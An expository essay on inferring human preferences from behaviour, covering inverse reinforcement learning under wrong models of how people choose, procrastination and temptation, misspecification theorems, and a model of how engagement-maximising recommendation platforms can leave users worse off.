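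Researchers usually cannot tell from a single action whether caching or planning produced it. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to distinguish the two. A participant chooses one of two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own second screen but occasionally leads to the other's, and on either screen a further choice may pay money. Suppose a participant chooses the left symbol, reaches the right symbol's usual screen, and wins. Caching favours choosing left again because that choice was followed by a win, whereas planning favours choosing right because it leads to that screen more often.

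Individual choices are too noisy to show which kind of learning produced them, but researchers can estimate how much each kind contributes from the pattern over many trials. People used a mixture of both. Signals in the striatum, a region that researchers had associated with model-free learning, also reflected both kinds. Daw and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner.

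The task works because the experimenters arranged for planning and caching to lead to different actions, which seldom happens in daily life. A smoker who lights up after coffee might have judged the cigarette worthwhile, or might be acting on a high cached value, an attraction to the smell of tobacco, or a habit formed over twenty years. These explanations all predict the same behaviour, so to tell them apart an observer would need to see how the smoker responds to a change, such as a smoking ban at the coffee shop, a move to another city or bad news from a doctor.

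## What does a learner get wrong if it assumes a single rational decision-maker?

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) programs treat the person as a single decision-maker who maximizes one reward function, apart from random slips, and don't try to separate planning from habit or craving. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans tried this assumption on a simulated procrastinator.

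### Nine days of procrastination

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which carries a penalty of 1, or wait, which carries no immediate penalty. One day of work finishes the task and earns a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn R. The learner knows the penalties but not R, which measures how much Alice cares about finishing. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

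A rational Alice would never do this. If R is clearly larger than the cost of the work, her best choice is to work on day one, because the work gets no easier and the penalty grows. If R is smaller than the cost, her best choice is never to work.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. The first, the "Optimal" model, assumes softmax choice with an unknown amount of randomness. After Alice had put off a task for six days, the model assigned a very high probability to R, her reward for finishing it, being too small to justify the work, meaning that she hardly cares about the task. When she did the work on the last day, the model's estimate returned roughly to its starting value.

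A simplified calculation reproduces both movements. Suppose Alice either cares enough to make the work worthwhile or doesn't, and is either reliable, taking the better option 999 times in 1,000, or erratic, choosing by coin toss each day. The learner initially treats all four combinations as equally likely. Six days of waiting have a probability of 0.99 if she is reliable and doesn't care enough, 0.016 if she is erratic, and almost zero if she is reliable and cares enough. After seeing them, the learner raises its probability that she doesn't care enough from 50% to 98%.

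Then Alice works on day nine and meets the deadline. If she were reliable and didn't care, she would do that only by a one-in-a-thousand slip, so the whole record now has a probability of 0.001 on that explanation. If she chose by coin flip, the record would have a probability of 0.002, whether or not she cares. The learner now infers that she is probably erratic, in which case nothing she did is evidence about R, and the probability that she doesn't care falls to 60%. It has treated the best evidence that she cares, meeting the deadline, as a sign that she acts at random.

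The second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. To see why, suppose k = 1, R = 2.4 and the reward arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. A naive Alice plans to start tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same comparison again. On day nine she can't put it off any longer, and 0.2 is better than nothing, so she works. This explains all nine days without any randomness, even though Alice values finishing at more than twice the cost of the work.

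The deadline helps the learner because it eventually forces Alice to show that she cares. Hyndman and Bisin (2021) model a similar task in which the cost of effort varies randomly over time. Without a deadline, naive hyperbolic discounters never finish. Sophisticated ones behave like time-consistent people who get a smaller reward for finishing. A learner that assumes consistency could therefore fit a sophisticated discounter's behaviour perfectly and still underestimate how much that person cares about finishing.

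A learner can also mistake other failings, such as limited attention, for preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention and a standard learner that assumes their attention is unlimited. So that the learner might fit their routes, the researchers let its reward function include a bonus for driving over patches of ice. The learner could then infer that a driver who hadn't noticed the ice enjoys driving over it.

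Hyperbolic discounting may be the wrong model of Alice too. *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* treats procrastination as several behaviours with different causes, and simulates people who delay because they are waiting as well as people who discount. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting models do not easily explain which tasks people put off, when they finally start, and why procrastinating often feels bad. The bad feeling matters most for inferring values, because a naive discounter does what seems best each day and so has no obvious reason to feel bad while procrastinating.

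### Predicting behaviour without knowing what someone values

Checking a model's predictions can fail to reveal that it is wrong about a person's preferences. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict another boring day every time and be right 99% of the time. A learner that infers the goal could in principle be right every day, but if it misjudges some details of the plan and gets two days wrong, it scores only 98%. Selecting for accuracy would then favour the first learner, even though it is wrong about what the person wants.

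The error shows up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the person takes it, while the first learner predicts 50 more days of boring tasks. A more careful observer might notice the error sooner. Someone studying for an exam goes about it differently from someone who reads textbooks for fun, and a learner that understood the goal should predict these details better.

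Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but not reassuring, because of what happened in language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, so researchers expected models with built-in trees to predict text better than models that treat it as a string of words. Instead, the simpler models predicted better, and the tree structure made a difference only in uncommon sentences. A person's goals may likewise make a visible difference to their behaviour only on uncommon days.

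Even perfect prediction under changed circumstances might not be enough to identify what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans's other example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise, so more data on his behaviour would not rule it out. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People judge cases like Bob's by drawing on their own experience of addiction, which is hard to write into a program as an assumption.

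Some behaviour may not be a choice. Suppose someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values. A learner that works from video first has to label what people are doing. If it labels the blow as an ordinary action, it will count it as evidence that the pilot wanted to hit someone. If it leaves the blow out, it assumes the blow reveals nothing about the pilot's values, though the pilot may be glad to have hit back. The learner can't tell which treatment is right, because the video doesn't show the mental processes that led to the blow.

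A learner can also be wrong about what the person knew or could do. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, the learner may infer that they wanted a walk. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because they can't properly judge the cheaper one, and a robot that misses this infers that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the option that is worst under their true reward function, and so becomes more confident that they want the opposite of what they really want.

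A choice may look irrational because the observer lacks information the person had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records often omit things the doctor could see, so a sensible treatment can look like a mistake. A learner with a long list of possible biases could find one that seems to explain the doctor's choice, which is a reason for caution about attributing every odd choice to bias.

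### Which wrong models are harmless?

These examples show that a wrong behavioural model can mislead a learner, but not how wrong it has to be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this mathematically, treating a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. Suppose that people really act according to g, while the learner assumes f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function that reproduces the observed policy:

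f(learned reward) = g(true reward)

A learner's model f of how people choose is robust to their actual behaviour g if the learned reward is close enough to the true one, whatever the true one is. The learned reward must also be close enough when f is correct, and people must never do anything that f makes impossible. Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". The lenient one requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, while the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

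Under the lenient standard, the softmax model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and, in every situation, takes the best action most often, whatever the exact probabilities. That includes the would-be quitter who slips on 27 occasions out of 100, but not the one who gives in to craving on 90. Because the theorem is an "if and only if", the softmax model is guaranteed to fail for some people like the second quitter. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no errors at all.

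Under the strict standard, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong value of α, its reliability parameter. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that softmax behaviour depends only on α multiplied by the reward. Someone with α = 2 who prefers tea to coffee by 1 behaves exactly like someone with α = 1 who prefers it by 2. A learner that assumes the wrong α therefore gets the strength of the preference wrong but the order right. This requires α to be the same in every situation, so the result doesn't cover people who become more erratic when they are tired.

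### Small errors with large effects

The same theorems show that no standard model tolerates any error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities, which describe where each action leads. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the problem remains even when the inferred ranking only has to be nearly correct. It uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Two reward functions picked at random are usually about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly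 correct ranking.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how this happens. A person can go straight home, which is worth 0 to them, or take a two-stage detour, which is worth 1. They discount by a factor of 0.90 per step, but the learner assumes 0.91. The learner could infer a reward of −909 for the first stage and 1,000 for the second. With the assumed discount factor, the detour is then worth −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1, so this reward function reproduces the person's choices exactly. With the person's real discount factor, the detour is worth −909 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9, so a machine that used this reward function to give advice would send the person straight home.

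A learner that is wrong about where actions lead can make a similar mistake. Suppose that a step to the right on ice takes you straight ahead, or diagonally to either side, with equal probability. One person values straight steps at 3 and diagonal ones at 0, while another values them at −3 and 3. On ice, stepping right is worth 1 on average to both of them, so they make the same choices. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first wants to step right and the second doesn't. A learner that watched them on ice without knowing it was slippery would infer the same preferences for both.

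The numbers in the detour example are contrived, and a learner that preferred small rewards would have chosen 1 and 0 instead. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Most of the difficulty comes from allowing every possible reward function. If only one transition carries any reward, for example, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, and this part of the difficulty goes away. Excluding implausible reward functions could therefore help, as long as the true one isn't excluded.

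However, I don't think the worry is only about contrived numbers. In the gym example, exercising brings a loss of 16 now and a benefit of 30 one step later. Its net value is −1 for someone with a discount factor of 0.5 and +0.5 for someone with a factor of 0.55. Any plan with a large loss now and a larger benefit later, such as quitting smoking, is similarly sensitive to the discount factor.

Another of their theorems seems less troubling. It shows that if the learner's model is continuous, as softmax is, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Someone who barely prefers tea behaves almost identically to someone who barely prefers coffee, but their rankings are opposite. The distance ignores how strong the preferences are, so it counts this as the largest possible error, although serving either person the wrong drink would do them little harm.

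All these results concern people who discount exponentially at a rate the learner gets slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the error can be when the person discounts hyperbolically and the learner assumes otherwise, as with Alice. Their work on non-exponential discounting does show that even a correct model of a hyperbolic discounter has limits. In nearly every environment, some other reward function would produce the same behaviour in the hyperbolic discounter but have a different best policy for a consistent agent. So even a learner with a perfect model of Alice's procrastination might be unable to infer what she would do without it.

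### A more hopeful result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows a similar problem. When actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be as close as you like to the learner's model, and the learner can still get their reward function badly wrong. The paper constructs such a case by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

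They then show that under certain conditions the error stays in proportion:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the true and assumed behaviour

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that once an action has become less attractive as the reward for something rises, raising that reward further never makes the action more attractive again. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make you switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

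Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that a learner can infer preferences well without a perfect model of the person. In one, ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad in a video game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were experts inferred the wrong location for the pad. Hong and colleagues then changed the learner's model step by step from an expert player to one that imitated the real players. The estimate improved as the model did, and they saw no case in which a small error in the model produced a terrible estimate.

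Skalse and Abate object that the measure of error is unsuitable, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have, and leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined. These seem like good objections to the theorem, but the experiments still provide some evidence. In each of them, the learner had only one unknown number to find, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not infer a reward function with −909 in one place and 1,000 in another. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about how much the learner knows in advance, which can be nearly everything for a game but is much less for a person's values.

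The bound also guarantees little when the gap is large, as when a person gives in to a craving on 90 occasions out of 100 but the learner's model predicts 27.

### When irrational people reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrationality can also make the learner's task easier, if the learner models it correctly. In one of their simulations, a learner tries to infer how much a driver merging into traffic cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead does the same if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot. The short-sighted driver drives worse, but the learner can infer more from their behaviour because it depends more on what they want.

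This simulation had four possible reward functions, so a learner that identified the right one with certainty would have gained 1.386 nats of information (the natural logarithm of 4). It gained 0.004 nats from watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, and 0.696 nats, about half the maximum, from watching the one who planned three steps ahead.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random decision problems. A learner with a correct model of the irrationality could infer more from irrational behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour when the irrationality was at its most informative strength. This was true of every kind except a form of loss aversion.

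Imperfectly rational choices can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfectly rational ones, and there is a proof that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose someone always prefers tea to coffee. If they are perfectly rational, they always take tea, so their choices never show how much they prefer it. A softmax chooser sometimes takes coffee, and how often they do so shows the strength of the preference. Something similar may be true of Bernheim and Rangel's addicts who check into locked clinics. If a learner knows about cravings, it can treat checking in as good evidence that the person wants to stop.

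The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat systematically irrational people as softmax choosers, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The softmax learner concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

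An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. A learner that knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength usually did much better than the softmax learner, and so did one that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, in which any error in the discount factor is potentially disastrous, because the theorems cover the worst case over all reward functions, whereas Chan and colleagues measured average performance over small sets of possible reward functions, 64 of them in the random problems.

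The study used only simulated irrational people because scoring a learner on real people requires knowing what they really value. The experimenters would have to infer that from behaviour or self-reports, using assumptions of their own. The study therefore shows what a learner could gain from a correct model of a person, but not how to get such a model.

Later work mostly accepts the diagnosis. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the standard behavioural models are well known to be wrong in most applications. Abdel Sadek and colleagues agree that modelling people's errors can improve inference, but note that earlier work that does this assumes a person's policy stays fixed over time. A smoker's policy changes, at least on accounts in which each cigarette strengthens the habit or makes the next craving more likely.

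## When does giving people more of what they consume make them worse off?

A host puts out a bowl of potato chips and a guest empties it. The host concludes that the guest likes chips and refills the bowl. The guest empties it again and goes home wishing they had eaten fewer. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have been glad of the refill. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this story to introduce a model of online platforms. The host infers the guest's preferences from behaviour, like a learner that assumes a single rational decision-maker, but also acts on the inference by refilling the bowl. The guest then eats more chips, which the host takes as further evidence that the guest wants them.

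Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims only to make its users better off, but it can measure only how long they stay, not how much they benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave advertising revenue out of the model to show that the problem doesn't depend on greed.

### One more item

A user watches a feed of items, such as videos or posts, one after another. Four quantities describe the feed and the user:

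- *p*, or moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to the automatic process. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- *q*, or span, is the chance after each item that the reflective process still has something to gain from more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective process while it still has something to gain. After that, items are worth nothing to it.
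- *W* is the outside option, meaning what the user could have got by spending the time on something else.

A session has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. This phase includes at least one item and lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second phase the user has had enough, but the automatic process may keep them watching. If the last wanted item doesn't appeal to it, the user leaves immediately and the second phase has no items. The user watches at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p). Each unwanted item costs W. This gives

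average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

Timing matters a little. If the automatic process always consumed one item before the user could leave, the second phase would average 1/(1 − p) items, adding one unwanted item per session.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items on average, and the results depend on p as follows:

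| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in items | Average net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

The last row describes a session that this user would not choose to start. The model assumes that the user's reflective process is sophisticated, so the user foresees the unwanted items and doesn't open the app if the whole visit has negative value. In this example, the user stops visiting once p exceeds 5/6. The 14-item session can happen only to someone who misjudges the feed or ends up on it without deciding to. Users can avoid it if they know whether visits tend to be worthwhile, even if they don't know p or q.

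### Longer sessions, then none

Suppose the platform starts at p = 0 and tests slightly more moreish content in a series of small steps. Sessions lengthen from five items to six, then nine, then ten. If the platform assumes that people watch what they value, every test looks like a success, while the user's net utility falls from 5 to 0. After one more small increase, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero net utility. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the platform's heaviest users.

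In this model, a sophisticated user is never worse off on average with the platform than without it, since they can always stay away. They are still worse off than they would be with a less moreish feed. Only users who are at least partly naive can be worse off on average than they would be without the platform.

The abrupt exit comes partly from how the model treats boredom. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which the value of each item shrinks steadily as the session goes on. Suppose the first item is worth 2, each later one is worth 80% of the one before, and W is 1. As p rises to 0.75, the average session grows to five items. Just above 0.75, it drops to four because the user starts trying to leave one item earlier. It then climbs to six before the user quits at p = 5/6. A platform that saw the drop would have some warning, though it might mistake it for ordinary variation.

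### The content manifold

A platform can't adjust p directly. It chooses content by features it can observe, such as topic, length or how many people clicked, and each choice brings a combination of p, q and v that it can't see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the *content manifold*. By analogy, some junk food is healthier than other junk food, but a cook who can make only junk food has different options from one who makes salads.

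Longer sessions can mean users are better or worse off, depending on which way the platform is moving on this manifold. If it can raise v and q while p stays at zero, sessions get longer because users have more to gain, and maximising session length also maximises their welfare. If it can raise only p, every increase in session length makes users worse off. The platform can't distinguish these cases using session lengths alone.

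Most real changes probably affect several quantities at once. A funnier video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. Suppose v = 2 + p, with q = 0.8 and W = 1 as before. Raising p from 0 to 0.55 lengthens sessions from 5 items to 6.2 and raises net utility from 5 to 6.5. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at p = 0.905, where sessions last 14.5 items. Refusing all moreish content would therefore also be a mistake for a platform, though in this example a smaller one than maximising session length.

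Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises session length is worse for users than the best content available, it must be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. A longer span and a lower value can make users worse off even without inner conflict. Suppose p = 0 and W = 1, and a short tutorial has value v = 3 and span q = 0.5. People watch two items on average and gain 4. A padded version with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 keeps them for five items on average, but they gain only 2.5. A platform that maximises viewing time will choose the padded version. The theorem assumes essentially only that some content on the manifold is worth watching. It doesn't establish the converse, so finding that popular content is moreish doesn't prove that it is bad for people.

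A second theorem shows that maximising session length does little harm when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Suppose p is never above 0.1, v is always within 0.1 of 2, W is 1, and the best feed produces five-item sessions. Maximising session length then loses users at most 1.23 out of a possible 5 or so. If p can be as high as 0.5, this bound rises to 3.1. The conditions are hard for a large platform to meet, because its content ranges from lectures to celebrity gossip, and it would need to know p and v to check them.

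### Telling chips from salad

Surveys are too rare to guide every recommendation, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out what kind of manifold the platform is on. The platform could then rely on session length where it agrees with the surveys.

A platform can ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If p and q are both 0.5 and W is 1, an average of half of each additional item belongs to the wanted phase, so a session that is one item longer is worth v/2 − 1 more on average. With v = 3, the average one-item session is worth 2 and the average nine-item session is worth 6. With v = 1.6, they are worth 0.6 and −1. Utility eventually rises with length when q is larger than p, because very long sessions then mostly reflect real interest, and eventually falls when p is larger. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the platform could infer that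 its content is valuable but also hard to leave.

It could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the model, someone who wants five items but watches nine has watched four unwanted ones, which implies p = 0.8. But the aim shouldn't be to eliminate unwanted items, because people who never visit have none, and the best feed in the example where v = 2 + p still produces 1.2 per session.

The model implies that people will regret the unwanted part of a session rather than its total length. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of everyday social media use, found roughly this. Regret correlated at 0.48 with the perceived gap between intended and actual time, but only at 0.20 with session length. Participants reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so a bad mood could have raised both.

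Counting visitors as well as measuring session length can help a platform detect harm to users. Suppose two people use a feed with v = 2 and q = 0.8, and their outside options are worth 1 and 0.5 per item. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the first person quits. The second stays, although their net utility falls from 7 to 4.7. A platform that tracked only the average session among remaining users would see an improvement, from 6 items to 10.7. If it also counted visitors, it would see that one person had left and that the total number of items watched had fallen from 12 to 10.7.

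In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on this idea but object that people don't simply visit or quit. In their model, a worthwhile session makes later visits more likely for a long time, while the effect of a merely gratifying one fades quickly. They prove that, under mild conditions, a platform can use the timing of visits to separate the two influences. They tested the method only on simulated data. Their model also leaves out long-term addiction, which is a serious gap because people who are addicted, such as smokers, also keep coming back.

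### Autoplay, breaks and menus

Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. In the model, this raises moreishness, p, because the reflective process has fewer chances to end the session. A break lowers p. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low moreishness and low value, and show that mixing items into a feed averages their parameters.

Suppose a feed has p = 0.8, q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, so its net utility is 1. Now replace one item in ten with a break that has no moreishness and no value, and assume q stays the same. The averages become p = 0.72 and v = 1.8, and net utility rises to 1.43. On a feed with p = 0.2, the same breaks reduce net utility from 4.75 to 3.78, because the user was already leaving on time and now sits through interruptions. Breaks therefore help only on some feeds, and users' responses to them show which ones. If many users leave as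 soon as a break appears, or more of them choose to add breaks as the platform optimises its content, the content is probably moreish.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the prediction about autoplay. The study randomly assigned 76 American Netflix users to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. Turning it off shortened the average session, initially about 56 minutes, by 17.6 minutes, and reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the control group. The time between sessions did not clearly change.

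The result fits the model, but the study measured viewing, not how much the lost minutes were worth to participants. Finding the remote to watch another episode also takes a little effort, which could shorten sessions without any inner conflict. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant said that playing each episode by hand made them notice they had reached the third. Before the study, 95% of participants had said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Either most of them were right and autoplay did them little harm, or they were naive about its effect.

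Offering more choices can have a similar effect to autoplay. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering the automatic process, a menu of five has a 67% chance. Longer menus also offer better options, so a platform that maximises viewing will often, but not always, make the menu longer than is good for the user. In one example from Kleinberg and colleagues, users are better off with two suggestions than one but watch less. The second suggestion increases the risk of getting hooked, so they watch only when something especially good is available.

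### Which assumptions matter?

The model treats items as independent, so a gripping video doesn't make the next one more likely to be gripping. But recommendation systems often follow a video with similar ones. *WatchLens* (2026) kept the home feed, the pool of videos and the interface fixed, and changed only how the watch page chose what to suggest next. Suggesting similar videos led people to watch more of them per session and for longer.

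Such streaks could make the model's estimates much too optimistic. Suppose half of all sessions land on a topic with p = 0.9 and half on one with p = 0.1, and the user can't tell which, either beforehand or during the session. The average p is 0.5, which would mean one unwanted item per session if items were independent. With streaks, the average is 4.6 unwanted items per session. In the example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, net utility falls from 4 to about 0.4.

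The model also keeps p fixed over time, but use may build a habit that raises it. Someone who starts at p = 0.5 and gains 4 per session could reach p = 0.8 a year later and gain only 1, even though the feed hasn't changed. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) fits a model of addiction to large-scale data from short-video users. In its simulations, recommending a more varied mix of categories reduced addictive behaviour, which suggests that variety may help with habits as well as streaks.

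The most doubtful assumption may be that the reflective process decides when to visit. People often open an app without thinking, or come across its videos embedded elsewhere. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. If the automatic process can start a session as well as prolong it, users may keep having sessions worth −4 and never quit altogether, so the platform would not get even that late warning.

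In the basic model, temptation affects how long people watch but not what they watch. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) lets it affect the choice of item too. Suppose people choose whatever has the highest average of real value and temptation. A documentary has a value of 8 and a temptation of 1, a comedy 5 and 6, and scrolling through another app 1 and 9. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls instead and gets a value of 1. If it recommends the comedy, the user watches it and gets a value of 5. But the same comedy could be a bad recommendation for a student who would otherwise be revising for an exam, and recommending nothing might be best. A platform that wants to help its users therefore needs to know what they would do if they left, which is often harder to observe than what they do on the platform.

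Users can also try to change what the platform shows them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users whose reflective process decides whether to open an item, while their automatic process decides how long to stay with it. Suppose a tempting item holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. An algorithm that maximises time will recommend the tempting item unless the user refuses it more than 60% of the time. Users give up whatever the item was worth each time they refuse it, so refusing is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. Otherwise, they end up with whatever best serves the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes it much easier for users to steer the algorithm. The analysis also covers chatbots that charge by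 use, where an engineer who wants a quick answer may get a long conversation.

All these calculations count only the reflective process's gains and losses as welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this perspective without trying to derive it from behaviour. The automatic process enjoys the unwanted items in some sense, but the model uses only whether an item appeals to it, not how much. If that enjoyment counted for 0.6 per unwanted item, the nine unwanted items at p = 0.9 would reduce welfare by 3.6 instead of 9, and the 14-item session would be worth 1.4 instead of −4. The user's behaviour would be the same under either definition of welfare, so no amount of session data could show which is right.

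## Can a learner recover preferences by modelling the competing processes?

A learner that makes a wrong assumption about how people choose can misjudge what they want. A better assumption would help, but the learner rarely knows in advance whether someone is impatient, misinformed or careless. Evans and colleagues therefore built a learner that infers these failings together with the person's preferences.

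Their learner considers a large set of possible people, who differ in how much they value each outcome, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount the future, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated. It starts by treating them all as equally likely, then updates the probability of each with Bayes' rule.

For each possible person, a short program simulates how that person would plan, and the learner calculates how likely they would be to do what the real person did. Smoking a cigarette can still be evidence that someone values smoking, but the learner now also weighs temptation and ignorance as explanations.

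The programs for naive and sophisticated people both use hyperbolic discounting and differ in a single term. To predict a choice they will face three steps from now, naive people use the discounts that apply today, as though the options will look the same when they get there. Sophisticated people reset the delay to zero, because they will be discounting from that later moment when they choose.

### Alice, Beth and the donut shops

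Evans and colleagues tested the learner on people looking for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice (not the procrastinator of the same name) takes the shortest route to the cafe but stops at the further donut branch on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids this branch, and eats at the cafe. A consistent person who knows the area would not do what Alice did, because she would go to the nearer branch if she wanted a donut and keep walking if she wanted the cafe.

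Temptation can explain both routes, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 24. The nearer branch is two steps from the start, the further branch is three steps from the start, and the cafe is two steps beyond the further branch. At the start, the cafe is worth 24/6 = 4 to Alice and the nearer branch 10/3 = 3.3, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the further branch, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe only 24/3 = 8, so she goes in.

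Beth has the same tastes but foresees this, so she treats the short route as leading to a donut three steps away, which is worth 10/4 = 2.5 at the start. A detour that reaches the cafe in six steps is worth 24/7 ≈ 3.4, slightly more than the nearer donut branch, so she takes the detour.

With these numbers, Alice would have gone to the nearer donut branch if the cafe were worth less than 20, and would have walked past the further branch if the cafe were worth more than 30. A learner that accepts temptation as the explanation can therefore conclude from watching her eat a donut that she prefers the cafe, though not overwhelmingly. Beth would take her detour only if the cafe were worth between about 23 and 30.

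The learner also allows for other explanations. Alice may choose very erratically, or may not know that the nearer branch is open. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been heading there without knowing that. Her route would then suggest that she likes noodles, but if she knew the shop was closed, it is no evidence either way.

In a further test, one person ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, reaching the cafe by Beth's detour. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. That is only slightly better than even, though it rises if the prior treats very erratic people as rare. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe lunch as noise, which made its predictions of later lunches vague. Still, the full learner no longer infers preferences by simply counting visits, the mistake that made the would-be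 quitter look like an enthusiast.

### Do people draw the same inferences?

Because Alice and Beth are fictional, Evans and colleagues compared the learner's inferences with those of people who saw the same maps. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the cafe, then Alice's or Beth's route. Asked to rate four explanations from 1 to 3, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above a wish for variety or a simple preference for donuts or long walks.

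In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier lunches and could not assume that the person knew which places were open. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. The judges and the learner agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route, but both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. Judging by the numbers above, this is probably because temptation fits these routes only if the cafe's value lies in a narrow range, so less restrictive explanations do better unless there is separate evidence of what the person wants. The first experiment supplied such evidence, but a learner watching a stranger usually lacks it.

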